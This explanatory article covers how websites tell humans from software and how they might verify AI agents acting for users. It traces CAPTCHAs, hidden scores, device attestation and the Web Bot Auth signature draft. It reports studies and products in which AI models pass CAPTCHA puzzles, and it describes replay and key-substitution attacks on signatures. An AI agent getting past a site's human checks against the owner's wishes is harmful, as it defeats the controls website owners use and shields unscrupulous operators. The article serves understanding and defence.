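# Verifying authorised AI agents on the web

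## How websites test for humans

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that carries out tasks on websites and other services for someone. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives the example of someone asking their phone to order a pizza. A program on the phone or on a remote server then visits the pizzeria's website and completes the order. Verifying an authorised agent means establishing for the website that someone really sent the program and allowed what it is about to do. Websites have little experience with this, but they have been telling people from software for nearly thirty years, and an agent that visits a shop's or an airline's website meets the systems built for that purpose.

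The *user* is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The *operator* is the company or person that runs the agent, as Google runs Gemini. The *website*, or "origin" in technical standards, is the party that receives a request and decides whether to serve it.

### What a request reveals

A visit to a web page begins when a program on the visitor's side, the client, sends a short message to the website's server, and the server replies. The client is usually a browser, but it doesn't have to be. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic between many websites and their visitors, describes clients as "unauthenticated by default". Anyone can write a new client without asking permission, which helped the web grow but also means that a website's operator can't be sure who or what is visiting.

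A website has some clues about whether a visitor is human. Every request comes from a network address, which the website needs in order to reply. Most requests also include the name of a browser, but the client fills in that name and can put anything there. A returning visitor's browser may send back a cookie, a small piece of data the website left last time. A visitor with an account may log in. The website can also record when each request arrives and how quickly the next one follows.

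All of these are weak evidence. If one address sends ten times as many requests as any other, the website could block it, but the address may belong to a VPN or mobile network that routes many people's traffic through it. To allow for this, Cloudflare suggests that a website that permits each client ten requests a second might permit a shared address a hundred. After the website sends a page, it usually cannot tell whether one person is reading it or a program is feeding it into a larger system.

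Website owners can also list the pages that automated visitors should leave alone, usually in a plain text file called robots.txt. A well-behaved crawler (a program that fetches pages in bulk, for a search engine for instance) reads the file first and follows it, but nothing forces it to. Cloudflare's *Control starts with transparency* describes the Robots Exclusion Protocol, the formal name for robots.txt, as a poor basis for a publisher's confidence in how crawlers will behave. Owners who wanted to block unwanted programs had to find a test that those programs would fail.

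### The puzzle

The search engine AltaVista introduced an early test for humans in 1997, on the page where anyone could submit a web address for indexing. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the server showed visitors distorted random characters and dropped the connection if it didn't receive a correct answer in time. In 2000, a group at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name CAPTCHA, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether a human questioner could tell it from a person, but in a CAPTCHA the questioner is also a program.

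*CAPTCHA*, the 2003 formal treatment by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, lists abuses that a test for humans could prevent. In November 1999, an online poll asked which graduate school was best in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their own school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with another. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Free email services had a similar problem with programs that opened thousands of accounts a minute. The other proposed uses were stopping programs that guess thousands of passwords, filtering spam, and keeping search engines out of pages whose owners had only been able to ask bots to stay away.

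A CAPTCHA takes a visitor's answer and returns a pass or a fail, which the website uses to accept or refuse a vote, sign-up or login. Under the 2003 definition, at least a share α of people must pass with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must yield a solution to a problem in artificial intelligence that researchers agree is hard. The test's code must be public, with only the random choices in each round hidden, so that nobody can pass by stealing a list of answers.

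A website can tell people from programs even if people pass its test only slightly more often, because it can repeat the test. If the best program passes one puzzle in ten, it will pass two in a row only one time in a hundred. But a person who passes nine in ten will pass two in a row only 81% of the time. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore admit any visitor who passes more than a set number out of *m* puzzles. To keep the chances of admitting a program and of rejecting a person both below ε, *m* has to grow roughly as ln(1/ε)/(β − η)², where β is the human pass rate and η is the best program's. Halving the gap between these rates requires about four times as many puzzles, which is too many for someone who only wants to read a newspaper.

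Von Ahn and his colleagues expected software to pass CAPTCHAs eventually, and noted that many AI researchers believed all such problems would be solved. They called the arrangement "win-win" because anyone who broke a CAPTCHA would have solved a useful problem. Von Ahn's later company reCAPTCHA, which Google bought in 2009, also used people's answers to help digitise books. By 2014 Google's software could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, according to *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014). Image puzzles replaced many of the text tests, but software now passes many of these puzzles too. However, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of a powerful Claude model that hesitated over an odd-one-out picture test until the test expired.

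### The hidden score

In 2014 Google introduced a box labelled "I'm not a robot". Ticking the box proves very little, so software also examined how the visitor behaved before, during and after the click. It showed a puzzle only if it could not tell from that behaviour whether the visitor was human. The box became optional in 2018, when *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) announced a version that never interrupts the visitor and gives the website a score.

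The website's owner adds a script from Google to a page. When a visitor does something important, such as logging in, the script obtains a token, a piece of data that serves as evidence of an earlier check or of a permission. The browser passes the token to the website's server, which sends it to Google with a secret that only the website and Google share. Google replies with a score between 0.0 and 1.0.

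Rijo lists the inputs to such scores: cursor movement, the rhythm of scrolling and typing, browser and device characteristics, the reputation of the network address and, in Google's case, any Google cookies already in the browser. Google's developer guide, *reCAPTCHA v3*, defines a score of 1.0 as "very likely a good interaction" and 0.0 as "very likely a bot". This scale treats bots as the opposite of good interactions, an assumption that fits AI agents poorly. Some scores come with reason codes. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* lists one code for behaviour that matches an automated agent and another for unusually heavy traffic, so the system can distinguish the two even though a single score covers both.

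The website decides what to do with the score. Google suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold and advises against blocking people outright. A bank might ask a low-scoring visitor for a second proof of identity at login, and a social network might send the visitor's comments to a moderator. Liu also proposed combining the score with information that Google cannot see, such as the customer's past orders. Rijo reports that once a website exceeds its free allowance, version 3 returns 0.9 for every visitor and gives no visible sign that the scoring has stopped.

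Cloudflare launched its rival product, Turnstile, in 2022. It runs a changing set of small tests inside the browser, which Cloudflare described at the launch as "looking for signals there is a human user". *The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, by Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore, reports that Turnstile and Cloudflare's full-page checks now appear 7.67 billion times a day by the company's own count, up from 2.14 billion in 2023.

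### Keys, signatures and tokens

The next kind of check relies on digital signatures, as do most of the proposals for verifying agents. A computer first generates a pair of very large numbers together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Software then uses the private key and a message to compute a signature, a string of characters that depends on both. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one letter of the message has changed. The scheme depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one.

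A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. The checker has to learn whose key it is some other way, for instance from a published list of keys. A thief who copies the private key can also produce valid signatures. A signature does not show that the signer is honest or that the message is true.

Signatures also make a better kind of token possible. A website needs Google to check a reCAPTCHA token. If the *issuer*, the party that hands out the token, signs it, the website can check it alone with the issuer's public key. A signed token can still be copied, because it is only data. The website can guard against copies by remembering the tokens it has already accepted, or by requiring each token to include a new value that the website has just generated.

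### Vouching for the device

In 2022, Apple and Cloudflare used signed tokens to let many visitors skip CAPTCHA puzzles. In this technique, called attestation, the maker of a device vouches for it. Pauly (2022) explained the steps to Apple's developers in *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens*.

A website answers a request from an iPhone with a challenge that names an issuer the website trusts. The phone contacts Apple, which examines certificates in a protected chip inside the phone and confirms that the owner's Apple account is in good standing. Apple can also check whether the phone requests tokens at a normal rate or at one that suggests it belongs to a fraud operation using many phones. If the checks pass, Apple forwards the request to the issuer, which may be Cloudflare, and the issuer signs a token without learning anything about the phone. The phone presents the token to the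 website, which checks the signature without showing the visitor a puzzle. A protocol called Privacy Pass prevents the website from recognising the phone by its tokens.

Hidden scores need far more data. According to Tatoris and Guerreiro in *Private Access Tokens*, Cloudflare's announcement of the token scheme, the most common CAPTCHA provider learns which site a person is visiting, their IP address and device, and how they move about the page, and it can combine this with data from their visits to other sites. With tokens, Apple knows the device but not the site, and Cloudflare knows the site but not the device. Cloudflare competes with that provider, so its claims about the provider deserve some caution, but its account of the tokens agrees with Pauly's.

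Tatoris and Guerreiro also wrote that visitors could now "prove they're human" this way. That is a stretch, because Apple checks a device and an account, not whether a person is using them. A genuine iPhone operated by a program has the same certificates as any other, and presumably only the check on its pace could stop it. Google Cloud's *Understand how Fraud Defense uses Private Access Tokens* describes the tokens more modestly, as one signal among several, with no penalty for a device that cannot produce one.

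Google has since gone further, requiring visitors it finds suspicious to scan a QR code with a phone. *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA* (Zhen and Hamilton, 2025) argues that software "can't affordably fake a unique human interacting with a unique piece of hardware". This argument applies to large-scale fraud, but not to a patient attacker with one real phone. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced a wider service that includes the check and is meant to judge bots, humans and agents together. Google still labels the check experimental. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the company is also trying out a test in which visitors make gestures at a webcam.

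Checks that require a vouched-for device shut out people who don't have one. On Android, the phone check needs a recent version of Google's background software, and some people run versions of Android without it, often for privacy. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Doctorow (2026) objected in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that the scheme will let companies block these people. For now they can choose a visual or audio puzzle instead, so the harm depends on whether that option remains available.

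### Who acts for whom

Suppose Maria sends a courier to collect her parcel from a depot. The clerk compares the courier's face with the photograph on a company badge. This is *authentication*, establishing who someone is. The clerk must then decide whether the courier may take the parcel, which is *authorisation*. The courier has no claim to it, so the decision depends on a note from Maria allowing them to collect that one parcel today. Her note is a *delegation*, a grant of limited authority to someone who still acts under their own name. The clerk therefore records the courier, rather than Maria, as the person who collected the parcel.

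A website should accept an agent only if the agent proves both its own identity and the user's authorisation. A thief who steals the authorisation would still fail the identity check. If a user instead gives the agent their password, and the website checks little else, the website will record that the user logged in personally. It also won't receive any limits the user set on what the agent may do.

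A user instructs an agent run by an operator, and the agent sends requests to a website. The website receives only those requests, and how much they reveal about the user and the operator depends on where the agent runs. In mid-2025 most agents worked through a browser on the operator's machines, according to Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for a standards meeting. Requests from these agents come from the operator's network addresses, which many users share. An agent inside the user's own browser can use the user's logged-in session, and its requests then look like the user's. One agent can also pass work to a second, which calls another service before anything reaches the website.

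According to the same Google slides, the anti-abuse systems behind the scores and puzzles put much of their effort into detecting automation of any kind, because abuse so often comes from automated software. AI agents are automated too, which makes them, in Google's words, "guilty by association".

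## Why being human stood in for permission and good faith

For most of the web's history, websites that treated automation as a sign of abuse were usually right. Their owners wanted to stop people from breaking into accounts, flooding servers with requests and committing fraud, such as clicking ads on their own sites to earn money. Many also wanted to stop companies from copying entire sites without paying.

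A single request rarely shows whether any of this is happening. A login attempt looks the same whether the sender owns the account or is working through a list of stolen passwords. The website's owner wants to know whether the visitor has permission and will act in good faith, which here means following the user's instructions and the website's rules, without deceiving anyone or putting a disproportionate load on the server. No website can determine either from a request, so websites tested whether the visitor was human, which was easy to measure, as a *stand-in* for both.

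The reasoning behind it went roughly as follows:

1. Abuse does serious harm mainly at scale. One fake account is a nuisance, and a hundred thousand can ruin an email service.
2. Software works at that scale far more cheaply than people do, so nearly all large-scale abuse was automated.
3. Nearly all welcome visitors were people. The main exceptions were search engine crawlers, and there were few enough of these for an owner to recognise them individually.
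4. A test that separated people from software would therefore separate most welcome visitors from most unwelcome ones.

The argument held even if some people were dishonest, because dishonest people acting by hand did little damage. People read slowly, get tired and usually manage one session at a time, so websites had never needed to write these limits into their rules. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing cameras, who might open five tabs where an agent could request thousands of pages in seconds. Load like this forces a website to turn visitors away. Cloudflare points out that a service that can handle 100 requests a second but receives 200 has to drop some, and can only do so at random if it can't tell visitors apart.

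People also have eyes. Someone who reads a free newspaper article sees the advertisements beside it, and the advertisers pay for the article.

An agent removes these limits even when its user is allowed to use the website. A customer who asks an agent to check a fare every ten seconds all night has permission to look at fares, but no customer would check that often by hand.

### A perfect test that misjudges visitors

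Some invented figures show why the stand-in worked and how it fails. Suppose a website is visited by 500 humans, 25 of whom are abusive, and 500 programs, 5 of which are welcome. With a perfect test for humans, the website admits every person and refuses every program. It wrongly admits the 25 abusive people and wrongly refuses the 5 welcome programs. Most owners would be happy with 30 mistakes in 1,000 visitors, or 3%.

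Now suppose that 200 of the 500 programs are agents acting for customers. The people have not changed, and the test still tells people from programs perfectly, but it now misjudges 225 of the 1,000 visitors, or 22.5%.

Better detection cannot fix this, because the test already classifies every person and program correctly. Let *w* be the number of welcome programs, and let *e* be the share of people and of programs that an imperfect test misclassifies. The expected number of misjudged visitors is then 25 + *w* + *e*(950 − 2*w*), so accuracy matters less as more programs become welcome.

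| Welcome programs (of 500) | Visitors misjudged if the test errs 10% of the time | Visitors misjudged if the test is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 124 | 30 |
| 200 | 280 | 225 |
| 475 | 500 | 500 |

Perfecting the test removes three quarters of the mistakes when 5 programs are welcome, but only about a fifth when 200 are. At 475, programs are exactly as likely as people to be welcome, so the test doesn't help the website decide whom to admit.

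Refusing all software can still be reasonable. With 200 welcome programs, a website that admitted everyone would misjudge 325 visitors, compared with 225 if it refused all programs. If every mistake does equal harm, refusing all programs remains the better policy until half of them are welcome. If admitting one abuser does as much harm as turning away ten customers, it remains better until about 455 of the 500 are welcome. Websites may therefore have good reason to keep out agents long after the human test has become a poor guide. To do better, they need information about which programs are welcome. A website that could recognise the 200 welcome agents would misjudge only the 25 abusive people.

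### How much traffic is automated

The even split in the example is close to what companies now measure, although they count requests or traffic rather than visitors. In June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that 57.5% of requests for web content were automated, a figure from Cloudflare Radar, the company's dashboard of internet measurements. Tech Times reports that Prince had not expected automated requests to overtake human ones until 2027, and that he called the classification "a bit messy".

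Imperva, a security company owned by Thales, gives a lower figure for an earlier period in its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), which puts automated traffic at 53% of the total in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. The company 51Degrees, which identifies devices and browsers for websites, counted only AI bots and attributed 13% of web traffic to them, according to Benjamin (2026) in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*.

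None of these figures means that most visitors are software. If one program requests a thousand pages for every five that a person opens, a few programs can produce most of the requests and an even larger share of the server load. Tech Times reports that bots accounted for about 35% of page views at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but about 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. The article attributes the recent rise to AI agents, but Cloudflare's 57.5% covers every kind of automation and does not separate out agents.

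How well being human stands in for permission and good faith depends more on how much of the automated traffic is unwelcome than on how much traffic is automated. Thales classed 40% of all traffic in 2025 as bad bots, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. That is about three quarters of automated traffic, so by this count automation still predicts abuse fairly well. The proportion is best treated as approximate, because Thales sells protection against bots and decided itself which ones counted as bad. It also now puts AI agents in a third category, separate from good and bad bots.

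### The visitors that people send

Two products launched in September 2026 made such agents available to ordinary consumers. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. In the first week Meta had to ask Stripe, which processes the payments, to raise credit limits.

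Regular use is lower than the headline number. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal data from a few weeks after the launch.

OpenAI announced personal agents called Dots on 29 September. Each has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their tasks.

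A website needs to know different things about such an agent depending on the task. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Lisbon, and the agent goes to the airline's public website. The page was made for people, so the agent fills in the same forms a person would and may have to pass a test of whether it is human. The airline loses a sale if it refuses all software, but if it lets the agent through, it still doesn't know whether a customer sent the agent or agreed to this fare.

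Managing a calendar is different because it happens behind a login. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that Muse users already connect the agent to their email and calendars. The calendar service has a record of whose account it is and that the user approved the connection, so a picture puzzle would add nothing. That record may not show how far the approval goes. A user who wants an agent to find a free hour on Thursday has not necessarily agreed to let it cancel a meeting with their manager.

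An agent can also skip web pages and call an application programming interface (API), the part of a service meant for other software. It sends a request in a fixed format and gets data back. Checking for a human makes no sense here, since every legitimate caller is a program. Services commonly give each customer a secret key instead. A valid key shows whose software is calling, but not whether the software is doing what the customer intended or will keep its demands reasonable. This is a real weakness. Imperva reports that 27% of bot attacks in 2025 targeted APIs, often with well-formed requests that passed authentication and differed from ordinary use only in their intent and scale.

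Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, predicts that AI agents will stop "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human" and will deal with businesses' own agents instead. Osmonbekov reports that Li also expects uneven adoption, because some businesses fear losing their relationship with customers. While adoption remains uneven, agents will keep meeting checks designed to stop them.

### How well software passes as human

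The worked example assumed a perfect human test, but real tests now let a good deal of software through. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran free AI models on their own computer against Google's reCAPTCHA and passed in 92.6% of 500 live sessions. Every session started in a fresh browser with no history and no Google account signed in, so a good reputation could not have helped the software pass. This is the most direct evidence available because the researchers used the system that websites run, although it covers only one company's picture puzzles.

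The models solved 58% of one type of puzzle and 43.5% of the other. They probably did so much better over whole sessions because a visitor who fails one puzzle can get another. Von Ahn and his colleagues had relied on repetition to keep programs out, but that works only if the visitor has to pass several puzzles, and repeated tries help a program that needs to pass only one.

A broader comparison, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), found larger differences between tests. It tested eight AI models on ten kinds of interactive puzzle in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 90.0% on clean pages. Its score fell to 79.2% when distracting content surrounded the puzzles, and to 62% on harder versions of five of them. The researchers then accepted a correct answer only if the model's clicks and drags fitted a plausible way of solving the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle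 that allowed this check, Claude's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with 45.0%.

These models were evidently better at finding the answer than at moving the pointer convincingly. This suggests that the hidden scores websites now use work better against them than the earlier puzzles did. But the simulation did not reproduce a commercial detection system, and newer models have come out since. The comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whereas Dots launched with GPT-6 Astra.

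Some developers now treat passing human checks as a normal part of an agent's job, because so many login and registration pages require them. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report*, by Ant Group's Venus Team (2026), describes a general agent that passed 79.9% of the 219 puzzles in the team's own test at the first attempt. On four tests by other researchers, it passed between 48.6% and 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 16.0% on the team's test but 90.0% in the simulation by Song and colleagues, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without details of the test.

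Many websites would not stop an agent anyway. DataDome, another seller of bot protection, tested 21,491 popular websites with ten bots, and 65.3% let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). AI requests to login pages had risen eightfold in six months.

A website's human check can favour the wrong visitors. It most reliably excludes agents whose operators tell them to stop at such checks. Those agents can't complete a booking, for example, while agents from less scrupulous operators can get through.

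### Wanted bots and unwanted humans

Cloudflare has spent years selling tools that check whether visitors are human, but in April 2026 it argued that the division between bots and humans was becoming the wrong one. "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", it wrote. Knowing that a visitor is human doesn't answer the questions that Cloudflare says website owners care about: whether some traffic is an attack, whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify its load, or whether a login from a new country makes sense for this customer.

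The visible signs of being human have also become less reliable. Cloudflare mentions people who use screen readers and employees whose company routes all their traffic through its own servers. Their requests may not look like those of someone with an ordinary browser at home. Cloudflare also describes a fan who writes a program to buy concert tickets because the sale opens at night. It sees "no meaningful difference" between an AI assistant booking such tickets and a person doing it by hand.

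That is convincing for a single booking but less convincing for a publisher, and Cloudflare's own history of the browser explains why. Browsers long maintained a compromise between readers and publishers. Readers could install ad blockers, but browser makers limited what the blockers could do. Publishers could design their pages, but accessibility standards pushed them to accommodate readers who needed a different presentation. An agent that fetches the text without displaying the page is outside this compromise. Nobody sees the advertisements, whether the text goes into one person's private summary or into training a model for a million users.

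Cloudflare still regards detecting automation as critical, and its newer tool Precursor looks for human patterns of behaviour across a whole visit. Cloudflare also divides AI bots into those that index pages for search, those that act for a person and those that collect training data. From 15 September 2026, websites new to Cloudflare block the last two kinds by default on pages with advertisements, as The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports. This default blocks agents even when their users have authorised them.

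### Services that need a person

Some services need the user to be a person because they depend on a person's attention, company or vote. This is an objection to Cloudflare's argument, but it applies to fewer services than it first seems to.

Advertisers pay for people to look at their advertisements, and an agent that reads an article for its user doesn't provide that attention, however honest it is. Being human is still not quite the right test, since a person who blocks advertisements doesn't provide it either. Attention matters to the publisher mainly because it brings in the advertising revenue that funds the page, so the publisher could do without it if the agent's user or operator paid instead. A shop already can, because it earns its money from the sale and loses nothing when an agent does the buying.

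A limit of one ticket per fan restricts how many tickets each fan gets, whether a human or an agent buys them. A tout who pays fifty people to queue online will pass any test for being human fifty times, while an agent that buys one ticket for one fan stays within the limit. The organiser needs to know that every ticket goes to a different person, which it can check by matching names at the door. Speed is a fair complaint, since agents could buy all the tickets before anyone else had a chance. The organiser could deal with that by giving everyone a day to register and then drawing lots.

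Elections have a stronger reason to refuse agents, even those their users have fully authorised. An election has to protect voters from pressure, usually by keeping their choices secret, and an agent that cast a vote would know how its user had voted. Its operator might know too. A human test would not be enough to secure an election, though, because each voter must also be eligible and vote only once. The students who flooded the 1999 poll on graduate schools with automated votes could also have voted several times by hand.

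Members of a dating site want to know that a real person is writing the messages and will turn up for the date. An agent can book the restaurant without deceiving anyone, but if it also flirts on its user's behalf, it deceives the other member, even with the user's permission. A human check at registration would not prevent this, because the user could pass it personally and then hand the account over to the agent.

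## Signed requests that show which service sent an agent

A website that wants to serve some agents and refuse others has to tell them apart. A protocol called Web Bot Auth gives agents a rough equivalent of the courier's company badge, which the clerk checked first in the parcel example. The agent signs each request, and the website checks the signature against a key that the agent's operator has published.

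*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version of Web Bot Auth. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which first proposed the protocol in May 2025, and Major works for Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted their draft on 1 September 2026, but it can still change. The protocol builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a finished standard from February 2024 that describes how to sign parts of a message in HTTP, the format that browsers and servers use. Web Bot Auth adds rules about what an agent must sign and where a website can find the key.

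### Why names, addresses and shared secrets fall short

Many agents already identify themselves in the User-Agent header, the field for the browser's name. Since a client can put anything there, a website that lets in "ExampleBot" also lets in any other program that uses that name. In addition, an agent built on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may have to send Chromium's name for pages to display properly, which leaves no clear place for its own.

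Operators can also publish the network addresses their agents use. An address is harder to fake than a name, but an operator that rents machines from a cloud company doesn't own their addresses. The cloud company lists them as its own, and little connects the operator's list to whoever is renting the machines today. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and slow, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

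Muse works in a browser on a cloud machine. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that 99.3% of the Muse requests in a DataDome sample came from cloud companies and content delivery networks. A website can tell from the address that such a request comes from a data centre, but the address reveals little about who sent it, because anyone can rent a machine in a data centre.

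An operator could instead agree a secret password with each website. This works for a few partners, but a new agent would need an agreement with every website it might visit. Secrets also become harder to protect and replace as more websites hold them. If an operator gave the same secret to a thousand websites, any one could impersonate the agent at the other 999. With digital signatures, the website needs only the public key, which it can't use to sign anything. Signatures also work without earlier contact between the operator and the website, which Meunier and Major required of the design.

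### Following one request

Suppose a user has asked for a flight to Lisbon, and the agent requests the airline's page of fares. Before sending the request, the agent's software adds three headers, which are labelled lines at the top of the message:

- Signature-Agent gives the web address where the operator publishes its keys.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with some details about the signature.
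- Signature holds the signature itself.

Meunier and Major give a sample request with these values:

| Item | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | signer.example.com | Where to find the operator's public keys |
| Covered parts | The website's host name and the Signature-Agent entry | What nobody can change without breaking the signature |
| created | 1700000000 | When the agent signed |
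| expires | 1700011111 | When the signature stops being valid |
| keyid | ba3e64== | A fingerprint of the public key |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Marks the signature as meant for this protocol |
| Signature | abc== | A placeholder for the real signature |

The host name is the part of a web address that names the server, without the page. The times are given in seconds since the start of 1970, so the sample signature is valid from 22:13:20 UTC on 14 November 2023 until 01:18:31 UTC the next morning. The keyid is a short string computed from the public key, so a website can check that the keyid matches the key it found.

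Every signature must cover either the host name or the full address of the page. It must also cover the Signature-Agent entry, because otherwise someone could intercept a request and substitute a different address for the keys.

To sign a request, the software writes out each covered part with its value and adds a last line with the times, the keyid and the tag. It signs this text with the private key. The website never receives the text, so it has to rebuild it from the request it received.

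The website's side of the check goes like this:

1. It reads the three headers and checks that the tag is correct and the signature has not expired.
2. It looks for a key with that keyid among those it has already fetched from the address in Signature-Agent.
3. If it finds none, it fetches the operator's *key directory*, a file of public keys that normally sits at a fixed path on that address.
4. It rebuilds the signed text and checks the signature with the key.
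5. It records the address of the directory, which now identifies the agent, and decides how to treat the request.

According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), a company that filters the website's traffic usually does all this before the request reaches the website.

Anyone can write any address in the Signature-Agent header, so a website has to fetch the directory to check it. The fetch uses an encrypted connection that shows which host replied, so the website learns that whoever controls the address has published this key. Until then the address is unverified, and Meunier and Major forbid websites from basing any policy on it.

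The fetch is also risky because a stranger chooses the address. An attacker could give the address of a private machine inside the website's network, or of a file large enough to tie up the server. The draft therefore advises websites to refuse private addresses and to limit the file's size and the time they spend on it.

A website keeps a copy of each directory to avoid fetching one for every request. It has to store each key with the address it came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on their own domain, and the website fetches it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but names a reputable operator's address in Signature-Agent. A website that searches its stored keys by keyid alone will find the attacker's key, accept the signature and record the reputable operator as the sender. The operator can't notice this or stop it by changing its own keys, because the website never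 fetches its directory. The draft prevents the attack by requiring websites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

If the directory won't load and the website has no saved copy, the website can't tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major want websites to treat such a signature as "unverified" rather than invalid, because the operator's server may be down. For the same reason, a website that has a copy should keep it when the directory fails to load. If the directory loads but no longer lists a key, the website should stop accepting that key.

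### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the address the website fetched publishes the matching public key. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

A fraudster can therefore pass the check by registering a domain that resembles an AI company's, publishing a key there and signing every request correctly. If websites block the domain, the fraudster can register another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

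Recognising those clients lets a website limit how many requests it accepts from one signing address, or allow more from an operator that has caused no trouble for six months. Websites already apply such policies to network addresses and browser names, but operators change their network addresses and other parties can copy browser names. A signature keeps working when the agent moves to another cloud company. Operators also have a reason to protect a good record, since a new domain starts without one.

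Browserbase, which provides cloud browsers for AI applications, wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, and compared the signature to a passport. Browserbase may vet its customers carefully, but the signature contains no evidence of that. The passport comparison is more accurate than the claim about intentions, because a valid passport doesn't show why the traveller has come. However, a platform's signature may name only the platform, while a passport names the person carrying it.

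The signature doesn't identify the user either. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. The airline might learn that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not who wants to fly to Lisbon or whether that person has agreed to a fare. The operator is meant to be publicly recognisable, though a separate draft covers agents that need to stay anonymous.

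A request can carry more than one signature, but the signatures don't establish a delegation. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent works through a remote browser run by another company. The agent signs the request, and the browser then adds its own signature, which covers the agent's. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. It can't tell from the signatures whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or what Alice authorised the agent to do.

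### Reusing a copied signature

Anyone who sees a signature can copy it, as with a signed token. Encryption hides requests from outsiders on the network, but a leaked server log or a third-party tool that mishandles requests could still expose the headers containing the signature.

Suppose a thief copies the sample signature the moment the agent creates it. The signature covers the host name but not the page, so the thief can attach it to a request for any page on the airline's site. It expires after 11,111 seconds, so the thief has about three hours and five minutes to use it. Although the agent only asked for a list of fares, the thief could submit booking forms or try stolen passwords on the login page, and every request would appear to come from the agent's operator.

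An agent can make a copied signature less useful by signing more of the request. It can sign the method (GET to read a page, POST to submit something), the path that identifies the page on the site, and the search terms that follow the path. It can also sign a digest of the request's contents, a short string that changes if the contents do.

| What the signature covers | What a thief can send before it expires |
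|---|---|
| Host name only | Any request to any page on the site |
| Host name, method and path | The same kind of request to the same page, with different search terms or contents |
| Host name, method, path and search terms | The same request with different contents |
| All of these and a digest of the contents | An exact repeat |

Meunier and Major recommend that the signature cover the request's method and path, but don't require it. They also leave a digest of the contents optional, because most automated requests only read pages, and a mandatory digest would force agents to hold the whole contents in memory before sending the request. This reasoning suits a crawler better than an agent that fills in forms. Pogorelec reports that 8.9% of the Muse requests in DataDome's sample reached sensitive pages, and that 81% of those involved forms, or about 7% of the sample. The contents of a booking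 form usually include the passenger's name and chosen flight, and without a digest, someone who copies the signature can change both.

Shortening a signature's lifetime also helps. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo. A one-minute lifetime would cut the thief's time in the example by a factor of 185. But if the lifetime is very short, a valid signature may fail when the agent's clock and the website's differ.

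Even if a signature covers every part of a request, someone could copy the whole request and send it again, which could matter if the request buys a ticket. As with tokens, the defence is to include a fresh value in the signed text, called a *nonce*, which the website accepts only once. Nonces protect only the websites that check them, and checking is harder for a website with many servers. If two copies of a request reach different servers at the same instant, both servers may find the nonce unused. To prevent this, the website has to look up the nonce and record it in a single step that applies to all its servers.

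The draft leaves all this to the website. Rijo reports that Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces and relies on short lifetimes instead. A website that wants a nonce can refuse a request and ask the agent to sign again with one.

### When someone steals the key

A thief who steals the private key can sign any request, without the limits that apply to a copied signature. The operator can respond only by removing the matching public key from its directory and publishing a new key. Websites that have stored a copy of the old directory will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they fetch the updated version. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep their copies for 86,400 seconds, so the thief could have up to a day to use the stolen key after the operator removes the public key.

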